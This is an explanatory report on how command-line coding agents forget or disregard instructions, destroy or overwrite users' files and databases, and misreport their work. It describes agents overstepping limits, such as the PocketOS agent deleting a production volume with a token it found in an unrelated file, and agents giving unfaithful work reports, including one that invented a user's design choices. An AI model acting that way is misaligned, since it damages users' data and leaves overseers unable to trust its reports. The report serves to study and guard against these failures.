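Agents can also follow an instruction file too faithfully. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also describes experiments by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date file in about 90% of choices. To a developer who has since changed the project, the agent would seem to have forgotten the change when it was obeying an old rule.

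### How much of it is forgetting?

Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.18% of command-line episodes to context loss and 48.50% to a failure to follow an instruction, although users often complain that agents forget. One possible explanation is that the larger category includes many unrecognized cases of forgetting. The judge used that label as a fallback, and a reader can seldom tell from a log what was in the model's context at a given moment.

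Tang and colleagues report that 94.18% of the attributions to instruction-following failure have direct support in the log. But a log can show that a developer gave an instruction and that the agent broke it without showing whether the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context in between. The judge also saw less of the agent's turns in long sessions, where compaction is most likely. To save space, the researchers cut long agent turns to 5,000 characters in short sessions and to as few as 500 in very long ones, but kept the developer's messages in full. The judge could therefore see the full instruction but less of what happened to it afterwards. Human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases.

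Forgetting between sessions is even harder to detect this way. The judge processed one session at a time, so if a developer wrote "I told you this yesterday", it could not check the earlier session.

But there would have to be very many hidden cases to close the gap, and Salle and colleagues' data suggest that there are not. They checked what agents did after compaction in the 44 Claude Code sessions. Agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%), and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Even just after a compaction, when forgetting should be most common, 26 of the 33 constraints that agents broke were still in the summary.

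Suppose, as a rough estimate, that compacted sessions contain half of all broken instructions. That is probably too many, although long sessions have far more turns. If 7 in 33 of those broken instructions concern a dropped rule, compaction would account for about 11% of all broken instructions. Applied to the 48.50%, that is about 5 percentage points of all command-line episodes. Adding all of it to the existing 4.18% would bring context loss to roughly 9%. Because the sample has only 33 violations, the added part could be twice as large, but even then most of the 48.50% would need another explanation.

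The timing of violations in the experiment with three rules is less clear-cut. Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so steps of about 1,400, which neither a summary that dropped the rule nor a crowded context can explain. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 15 of the 21 runs that broke a rule first did so after a summary had dropped it. But those models dropped rules at almost every compaction, so a later violation would usually have followed a dropped rule, whatever caused the violation.

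Some failures fall between forgetting an instruction and disregarding it. Salle and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context. An instruction may therefore lose its influence long before the harness removes it, and McMillan's exploratory result is consistent with this. With logs of the exact prompt at every step, researchers could tell whether an instruction was present, but not how much weight the model gave it.

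Users speak of forgetting partly because unreliable compliance looks like it. Opus 5's best result was following a rule on 78% of tasks. If tasks were independent, an agent with that rate would have a 71% chance of breaking the rule at least once in five tasks. The developer would often see the agent obey the rule several times and then break it, and would naturally conclude that it had forgotten. Real tasks are not independent, since violations are more likely on some than on others, but the pattern would be similar.

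### Which remedies work?

The simplest precaution is to move lasting instructions from the conversation to the main instruction file. Claude Code reloads this file after every compaction, which reliably keeps the instructions from being lost, but the agent may still fail to follow them. It is also unclear whether instruction files improve the work overall. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cites an ETH Zurich study in which they tended to lower task success and raised costs by over 20%, while other studies in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that they helped or made no difference. It seems prudent to keep the files short and include only what the agent could not work out for itself.

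There is less evidence that written plans help than their popularity suggests. Codex CLI offers a plan mode and a goal of up to 4,000 characters that stays attached to the session. When Salle and colleagues saved the entire earlier conversation to a file and told the agent where it was, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. A plan on disk may therefore help an agent find its place after compaction less than expected, even though agents recover well from their files. Tang and colleagues also describe agents that ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list, so having a list does not ensure that an agent will use it.

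The evidence for shorter sessions is stronger. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, compactors kept about 90% of constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long and far fewer at 100,000. This favours compacting early, but that also means compacting more often, and Salle and colleagues show that losses accumulate. Starting a new session for each unrelated task avoids both problems, provided that the developer has written down the rules that still apply.

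*AutoCompact* (2026) tries to improve the timing by training a model to compact when it finishes a stage of the work. It also keeps the original task text unchanged, which protects a rule in the developer's first message, although a rule added in a later message still depends on the summary. Pass rates fell when the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to compact, so compaction itself was helping it complete tasks.

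Wang and colleagues' remedy also covers later messages. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. Retention rose above 90% in all three test settings. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, but they measured it mainly with two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%. There are many more ways to break a rule in a real coding session. Still, the method is cheap to run and targets the instructions that summaries tend to lose. Users can imitate it by repeating important rules after a compaction, which in the inbox experiment cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

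Automatic checks are the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In Claude Code, a developer can write a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. A hook can block edits to a protected folder, for example. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt alone. Such checks address both forgotten and disregarded rules. They work best for rules that a program can test, such as "run the tests before committing", and less well for rules that call for judgement, such as "keep the change small" or "ask me if you're unsure". Developers also usually don't write checks for instructions they give only in chat.

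## How do agents come to change or delete the wrong thing?

A check that protects a named folder is only as reliable as its method for determining where a command will take effect. In several well-known accidents, an agent meant a command for a temporary copy, a new folder or a test system, but the command affected something the user needed.

Agents mistakenly overwrite files at least as often as they mistakenly delete them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which classified public reports of agents harming users' files, writes accounted for 44% of the reports and deletions for 39%. In some cases, agents replaced source code with placeholder text, cut files to zero bytes or replaced real data with invented data. An overwritten file can be harder to notice than a deleted one because its name is still in the folder.

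### Commands that fail while the agent carries on

Most terminal commands act on the working directory, the folder the terminal is currently in. Suppose an agent tries to empty a folder called "build" by running `cd build; rm -rf *`. The first part moves into the folder, and the second deletes everything in the working directory. If "build" does not exist, the first part fails, but the terminal still runs the command after the semicolon, so the agent deletes the contents of whatever folder it was already in. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` would prevent this, because the second part would then run only if the first succeeded.

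Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, lost files to a similar fault in July 2025. According to Slashdot, he asked the agent to move files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files.

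Windows can treat a move to a folder that doesn't exist as a request to rename the file, which probably explains the loss. The first file takes the name meant for the folder, then each later file takes the same name and replaces the one before it, until only the last is left. If the agent had listed the new folder's contents before moving anything, it would have received an error.

This case is better documented than most because Gupta filed a report in Gemini CLI's bug tracker with what he presented as the full session log. The explanation for the loss is less certain than the loss itself, because Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had analysed the failure with the help of AI. His statement is quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage.

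Commands can also succeed and do something the model did not predict, because terminals differ in how they read the same text. Users of the code editor Cursor, whose agent runs commands through the same terminals, have reported two examples:

- In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent wrote a renaming script for one terminal language, bash, and ran it in another, zsh. The script overwrote 883 files.
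- In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a reply to the user explains that a path can lose its quotation marks as it passes between two Windows terminals. The path then shrinks to the root of the drive, and the command deletes far more than the intended folder without using the Recycle Bin.

Neither user had asked for anything ambiguous. A model that understood the request perfectly could still have made these mistakes.

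Agents correct themselves more often when the terminal returns a clear error. In Tang and colleagues' data, agents corrected themselves in about 20% of the execution errors that had a visible resolution, compared with 3% for failures of all forms. An agent that deletes the wrong folder usually gets no error message, because the command itself ran successfully.

### Folders that lead somewhere else

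In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. His post is the only source for the account and has since disappeared from the site. Two press articles preserve most of the details, but they disagree on how the deletion happened.

The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, and the agent first had to clear out the old one.

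The old mirror contained 614 junctions that pointed to the developer's live project. A junction is a Windows folder that holds no files itself but points to another location on the computer. Most programs treat it as an ordinary folder and can open the files at that location through it. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted the project files they led to, when it should have removed only the junctions.

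The cleanup deleted 55,550 files. About 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 came from the live project. The cleanup ran at roughly 540 files a second, so the developer had little chance of stopping it by hand.

The same article says the agent failed to recognise the junctions as pointers. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the project's script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. That script protected junctions at the top level of the mirror but not those nested inside other folders.

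The two versions may describe the same event. A script that checks only the top level for junctions would treat every nested one as an ordinary folder, and a journalist could fairly summarise that as not recognising junctions. If the more specific version is right, the agent had already tried to guard against junctions but its check missed the nested ones, so telling it to "be careful with junctions" might have made no difference. A test run that listed the real location of every file before deleting any would have exposed the problem under either version.

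The cleanup also destroyed the developer's local version history. Git keeps a project's past versions in a hidden folder inside the project, and the cleanup deleted the parts of that folder that store file contents and the record of changes. Git's index, which lists file names, survived, so Git could still list thousands of files that it could no longer restore. The developer had no copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

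### Test systems, live systems and a token that reached both

Developers usually keep a test system, often called staging, separate from the production system that customers use. An agent needs to know which of the two a command will affect, but the command may not make this clear. Tang and colleagues mention a mild case in which an agent deployed the wrong page to a live website.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a far worse experience on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor's, running Claude Opus 4.6, so this was an editor and not a command-line program. But it did the damage with a single terminal command, which Claude Code or Codex CLI could also have run. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence:

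1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging and found that a login credential did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a password that lets a program give orders to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a deletion request that identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.
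5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. The backups that PocketOS could see went with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, although a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. Nothing in the request showed which environment the volume served, so the agent would have needed to look that up before deleting it.

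The mistake was possible because the token PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains could also delete a production volume. Crane says the company had no idea it could do this, and he writes that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Railway disputes this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or one environment. PocketOS's token had the widest setting, which covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. The two sides agree on this last point, which matters most for other users because developers can't restrict access they don't know they have granted.

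### What PocketOS got back

PocketOS recovered its data, but many accounts of the incident end before the recovery. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Skye Jacobs therefore described the missing months as a permanent loss in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* estimated that three months of data had been lost.

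Railway then restored the database from "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site for emergencies such as hardware failure. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full". The lasting damage was much smaller than the first reports suggested, though rental firms still spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could not see.

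Abdelwahab also explains that the agent's deletion took effect at once because it was sent by a program, whereas anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs and delayed the deletion of the associated backups as well.

This protection covers only the deletion of a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later Railway customer asked for the same rescue after erasing tables from inside a database. The reply on Railway's forum called this a very different scenario because no volume had been deleted. The 48-hour delay likewise doesn't apply when an agent sends a destructive command to the database.

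### Requests to "clean up"

Some wrong deletions happen because an agent reads a harmless-sounding request too broadly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful actions by coding agents, gives the example "prepare the directory for a clean run". A colleague would probably remove the temporary files from the last run, but an agent could take the request as permission to delete everything in the directory.

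*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looked for such requests systematically. The researchers reworded harmless instructions and grouped 437 versions that led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, to cause harm. Several of the groups involve an agent that reaches a tidy result by destroying information:

- To get a clean start, the agent empties a whole area, including files that Git is not tracking and cannot restore.
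- To make two folders match, it deletes every item that exists in only one of them.
- To tidy a spreadsheet, it changes or drops rows in the original file.

The researchers deliberately searched for wordings that would cause trouble, so the examples don't show how often ordinary requests end this way. They do suggest that it helps to state the limits of a request. "Remove the files that the last run created, and nothing else" leaves much less room for error than "clean up".

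Agents sometimes delete more than they were asked to. In the discussion of Gupta's case, one user reported that Claude deleted an entire file when asked to remove a single function, and another described the same thing happening with a single test.

An agent can also destroy data without running a delete command. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data wanted passwordless login and used Terraform, a tool that reads a description of a cloud system and alters the system to match. Terraform can make some changes only by removing a component and creating a new one. The agent's edit to the description of the user pool, which stores customer accounts, required such a replacement. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next changes would have deleted the pool again. A reviewer would have seen only a few changed lines of settings in the edit, but the danger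 was visible in Terraform's plan, the list of actions it produces before it acts.

### How often is the damage hard to reverse?

Tang and colleagues labelled 11 of their 16,118 episodes as damage that was hard to reverse. The study covered 20,574 sessions, so that is about one such episode per 1,870 sessions.

With only 11 cases, chance alone makes the rate uncertain. If such episodes occur independently, that count is compatible with a true average of 5.5 to 19.7 (the 95% Poisson interval, a standard range for counts of rare events), or between one per 3,750 sessions and one per 1,045.

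| Setting | Hard-to-reverse episodes | Sessions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | about 6 | 8,343 | 1 per 1,390 | 1 per 3,800 to 1 per 640 |
| Editor | about 5 | 12,231 | 1 per 2,450 | 1 per 7,500 to 1 per 1,050 |
| Both | 11 | 20,574 | 1 per 1,870 | 1 per 3,750 to 1 per 1,045 |

The split between the two settings follows from the published percentages. The intervals overlap too much to show whether the command line is more dangerous in this respect.

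At the combined rate, a developer who starts five sessions every working day would have one such episode about every 18 months, and a company with 200 such developers would have more than 130 a year. Serious accidents can therefore be rare for any one person and still happen often enough to appear regularly in the news.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the count. Other sources of error are probably larger, including mistakes in the severity labels. Of the 100 episodes used to check the LLM judge, only nine seem to have involved any damage. At the measured rate, 100 episodes would contain an average of 0.07 hard-to-reverse cases, so the check very likely included none, and the judge's accuracy on this label is unknown. If even 1% of the 1,361 episodes labelled "easily reversed" were actually hard to reverse, the number of hard-to-reverse cases would rise from 11 to about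 25.

The repeat analysis with Claude Opus 4.8 does little to narrow this down. It found 362 episodes in 500 sessions. Up to seven of them, or about one per 70 sessions, could have been hard to reverse without taking the share of episodes above 2%. Nothing suggests that the true rate is that high, but the analysis could not have ruled it out.

Sessions missing from the dataset are a more serious problem. One of the two logging tools in the study saves its records inside the project folder, and the researchers collected those records from GitHub. If an agent wipes the folder before the developer uploads it, the record is lost too. The developer who lost 48,218 files had no remote copy, so his session could not have entered a dataset built this way. A company whose agent deletes a customer database also has good reason not to publish the log.

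Other damage goes unnoticed during the session. Among the public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the user's awareness was known, 10% of users discovered the harm later and 8% never did. Tang and colleagues count only episodes where the developer objected, so they would miss most of these cases.

The figure of one per 1,870 sessions may overstate permanent data loss in these logs, because "hard to reverse" also includes much less severe damage, such as when an agent downgraded the core packages in a model-training setup. As a rate of serious damage in general, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high because of the missing sessions.

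The 11 cases also differ from the accidents in the news. In most of them, the agent exceeded an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. Another agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted work that the developer had not yet committed. None of Tang and colleagues' examples involves a mistaken path or a hidden link. This is either because disobedience causes more serious damage than bad paths do or because bad paths tend to destroy the evidence.

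*InfraBench* (2026), a controlled study, tests agents on repairing servers and databases. Its researchers reviewed recorded actions from 515 trials and flagged three destructive actions on files, including deleting a live copy of a database's data and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its network. That rate is far above Tang and colleagues', but it is only a rough indication, because repairing servers is riskier than ordinary programming and the researchers warn that unflagged actions were not necessarily reviewed.

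Smaller changes to the wrong thing are much more common. On system tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, up to 53% of runs altered the environment in ways the task did not allow. Some agents installed extra software, and others ran `git checkout`, which can discard the developer's uncommitted edits. In up to 21.5% of cases on coding tasks, agents changed code they were supposed to preserve. Such an edit is usually easy to reverse if somebody notices it.

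### Which safeguards would have helped?

The table applies five safeguards to the three incidents. The answers involve some judgement because the published accounts leave out details such as the exact folder layout.

| Safeguard | Gemini CLI move | Junction cleanup | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote backup | Would have restored the files | Would have restored everything uploaded | Did restore the data |
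| Narrow credentials | No effect, as the agent needed these files | Would have stopped it if the agent could only read the live files | Would have stopped it if the token covered only staging |
| Sandbox | Might have blocked the moves | Would have stopped it if the live files lay outside the permitted folder | Would have stopped it only by blocking the network |
| Confirmation prompt | Unlikely to help, as the commands looked right | Unlikely to help, as the fault was inside a script | Might have helped, as the command named the deletion |
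| Delayed deletion | Little effect, as the files were overwritten | Would have helped if the script had used the Recycle Bin | Would have given PocketOS 48 hours to undo it |

Remote backups are the only safeguard that would have helped in all three cases. They work whatever caused the loss, but the copy has to be out of the agent's reach. The junction cleanup destroyed a local Git history, and the PocketOS deletion removed access to the backups attached to the volume. Backups also can't restore work that was never copied to them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 17% of the reports with a known outcome involved partial loss, such as work not yet saved in Git. A developer who uploads her work before each agent session can lose only the work done in that session.

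Narrow credentials prevent the damage without relying on the model's judgement. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been limited to staging. On a developer's own machine, the equivalent is to run the agent under a separate user account that can change only certain files. The operating system applies those permissions to the real file, so a junction cannot get around them. The difficulty is finding every credential on the machine. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, not one it had been given for the task, and many developers' machines hold forgotten tokens like that.

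Sandboxes restrict less than their name suggests. In Gupta's case, the agent reported that it could not search outside the project folder for the missing files, yet its move commands had apparently sent them there. The restriction seems to have applied to searches but not to moves. Even a sandbox that blocked every write outside the project folder would leave the files inside it exposed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 29% of the reports involved harm to system files or to personal files outside the project, and another 13% involved secrets such as passwords, so most of the reported harm took place in the folder where the agent was supposed to be working.

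A strict sandbox also interferes with ordinary work. Package managers write to shared folders, and many developers work across several projects at once, so users have reasons to loosen the limits. They have reasons to loosen network blocking too. Codex CLI's default settings would have stopped the PocketOS request, but an agent working on a staging system hosted on Railway needs to contact Railway. Staging and production shared one web address there, so permission to reach staging would also have let the agent reach production.

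Confirmation prompts look weakest in these cases because they show a command's text, while the danger usually lies in its effect. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists many forms of permanent deletion, including a synchronisation command with a delete option, a line in a Python script and a request to a cloud service. A prompt or hook triggered only by `rm` would miss all three, and would also have missed the junction cleanup if the agent ran its script as a file.

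Even a clear approval prompt helps only if the user pays attention to it. The PocketOS command contained the word "volumeDelete", which an attentive developer would probably have questioned. But only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a plainly dangerous command, and Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let Claude Code act without asking because it saves time. Crane proposes a stronger check, in which the provider requires a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as a code sent by text message. If providers required this only before irreversible actions, users would see it rarely enough to take it seriously.

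With delayed deletion, the user doesn't have to spot a mistake in advance, as long as she notices it before the delay ends. In the public reports where users' awareness was known, 83% noticed immediately. The true share is probably lower, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed. Delayed deletion also can't restore overwritten files or undo commands sent inside a database, so it can't replace a backup.

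The easiest way to protect a project from a command-line agent's mistakes is to make a remote copy before the session starts. Anyone whose machine can reach a production system should also check what each stored token can delete.

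## How often do agents report success that their work does not support?

Backups and delayed deletion protect a developer only if she learns that something went wrong. Her first source of information is usually the agent's work report, and a wrong report can hide any of the failures described above. The most direct study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%).

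An unfaithful claim is a statement an agent makes about its own work that the session's records contradict or do not support. Those records include the commands the agent ran, their output and the files it read.

### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang and colleagues looked for clear examples among 1,221 annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They could not settle 56 of these from the records, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories.

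| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again to see everything. The web page still asked for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items. There were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, although nothing it had observed singled out that component. |
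| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported the change as made to a different part of the interface. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Overstated success takes three main forms. In 110 claims, the agent described unfinished work as complete. In 71, it said the code would handle a situation that it did not handle. In the other 56, it treated an intermediate step it had completed as proof of the final result. For example, one agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to run inside. The test passed and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

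These shares cover only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users can often catch a false "it works now" by trying the feature, but they may never have a reason to revisit a wrong explanation of a bug. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

### Two reports of finished work

In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project.

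1. The agent merged the changes, and 225 tests passed.
2. It pushed (uploaded) the result to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done."
3. The pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. Nothing in the pull request had changed.
4. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
5. The agent tried a second push, which also left the pull request unchanged. It then found the fork, pushed the work there and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

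The tests really had passed and the first push really had succeeded. Only the claim that the task was finished was false.

In another case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The agent had also run a real health check here, but the result was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not started.

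Passing tests and a healthy service are the usual signs that an agent's report is sound. Both signs were present in both cases, but they were evidence of something other than what the agent claimed.

### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim?

A rate cannot be calculated from the 339 claims because each came from a complaint. So Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' dataset and selected one report per session where they could. They excluded reports that were not about work or whose scope was unclear, which left 435.

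One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and a second verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records could not settle did not count against the report.

Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Allowing only for sampling error, the 37.24% is compatible with a true rate between about 33% and 42%.

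Yang and colleagues warn that the figure describes only their sample, not the whole dataset. Because they took one report per session, a report from a long session with many reports was less likely to be chosen than one from a short session. Some of the unsettled claims were probably unfaithful too, so the true share in the sample is probably higher.

The rate per claim is much lower than the rate per report. Yang and colleagues' published results for their automatic detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 settled claims (21%) were unfaithful. The average report in that set made almost six settled claims. Most claims in a report are therefore faithful, but there is a good chance that at least one is not.

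### What happens after a user objects

Yang and colleagues followed 286 challenged cases until the agent and user had dealt with the problem. This took a median of 3 further user turns and nine at the 90th percentile. A minority of long disputes raised the mean to 4.29. The agent spent a median of 5.57 minutes responding and running tools, with a mean of 12.71. These times exclude the gaps in which the user was reading, checking and typing, so the total time for the user was longer.

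Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases, in 40.28% of their messages compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions.

The false report caused only some of this extra work. In the pull request case, somebody would have had to push the changes to the fork even if the agent had reported accurately, though the user would have known sooner. The figures also cover only the cases that users caught.

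### Severe cases are much rarer

The AI research organisation Transluce used a much stricter threshold in a 2026 study of 8,600 transcripts from Baumann and colleagues' dataset and its own internal work. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Transluce defines overselling as a message that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports.

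Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts against a long set of written rules. Under these rules, a case counted as severe only if it was flagrant, such as an agent reporting success after seeing a test fail, or had serious consequences, such as a false claim about untested code the agent had put into production. The judge could not call a case severe if the agent seemed to have made an honest mistake, and had to decide any doubt about severity in the agent's favour.

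In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool it used to ask questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent invented a choice and saved it as the user's decision. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The threshold excludes milder cases. In one, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page behind a login that the agent could not get past. The agent had written the link and the deployment had succeeded, so the link was probably there. Transluce counted this as overselling, but not as severe. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, it would probably count as an unfaithful claim, because the agent said it had verified something it never saw.

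### When the task is to read every file

It is often hard to tell from everyday logs how much of a task an agent completed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by giving agents review tasks with files they could count. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each involved 100 to 519 files, which together fit in the context window of every commercial model tested. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review.

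The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. If an agent left any file untouched, an LLM judge classified its report as admitting the gap, not mentioning it, or explicitly claiming a full review.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those runs and did not disclose the gap in another 213. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

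| Model (program) | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex CLI) | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
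| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex CLI) | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Codex CLI) | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| Grok 4.6 (Grok Build) | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Antigravity CLI) | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| Four open models (Claude Code) | 400 | 156 | 61 | 33 | 150 | 75.0% |

Gemini has only 40 runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

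The ranking depends on whether saying nothing about the gap counts as a false report. Grok 4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims but did not mention the gap in 54 runs. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about it but falsely claimed a full review in 36 runs.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

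In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, with 600 runs under each condition. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. That is a fair reading of the incomplete reviews, but across all 600 runs misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so a user who requires subagents would still receive fewer of them.

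The high rates partly reflect the choice of tasks. The researchers made the file collections large and complex because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The results apply to long, tedious reviews, and the rate for a typical bug fix could be much lower.

### Reports at the end of a large project

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can build and improve other AI agents. The study compared the final reports of five models, all running in Codex, with the records of the work. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and in 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing one. Overall, this happened in 9 of 61 reports (14.8%). The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

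This rate is probably lower than Yang and colleagues' because the audit counted only completion claims that the records contradict. It did not count false remarks about details or claims that were merely unsupported.

A report can also pass such an audit and still leave the user badly informed. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on example cases that the builder could see, but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. A report that gave only the first score would have been accurate, but the user would not have known how poorly the agents did on the hidden cases.

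The AgentSWE study gives another overclaiming figure, 13 of 33. It counts cases where the agent being built misreported its own results when the researchers ran it, so it does not directly measure how accurately coding agents report to developers.

### Why 37%, 27% and 2% can all be right

The table sets the five main results side by side.

| Study | Denominator | What counts | Does a user have to object? | Result |
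|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | Any false or unsupported claim, however minor | No | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Command-line misalignment episodes | Misreporting that impeded the developer | Yes | 26.66% |
| Transluce | Sessions | Severe overselling only | No | 1.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Test runs | A false claim to have reviewed every file | No | 35.9% |
| Wang and colleagues (AgentSWE) | Final reports | A completion claim that the records contradict | No | 14.8% |

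The 26.66% from Tang and colleagues is a share of episodes and not a failure rate, but the three results from everyday sessions can all be expressed per 100 sessions:

- Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions and found a report with an unfaithful claim in 162, or 32 per 100. They examined no more than one report in each session, so the true number is at least that high.
- Tang and colleagues found about 68 episodes per 100 command-line sessions. At 26.66%, that makes about 18 episodes of misreporting.
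- Transluce found about 2 sessions with severe overselling.

Different definitions explain most of these differences. The count falls from 32 to 18 when it includes only problems that a developer noticed, objected to and lost time over, and to 2 when it includes only the worst cases. The three sets are not strictly nested, because a severe case can escape the user's notice and a session can contain several episodes. The studies also used overlapping but different collections of sessions, so the exact ratios mean little.

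The 37% figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to trust a report without checking it. The rate of 18 episodes per 100 sessions is a better guide to how often she will argue with an agent about what it did. At five sessions per working day, Transluce's rate amounts to one severe case about every 11 working days.

### Unsupported, false and deceptive claims

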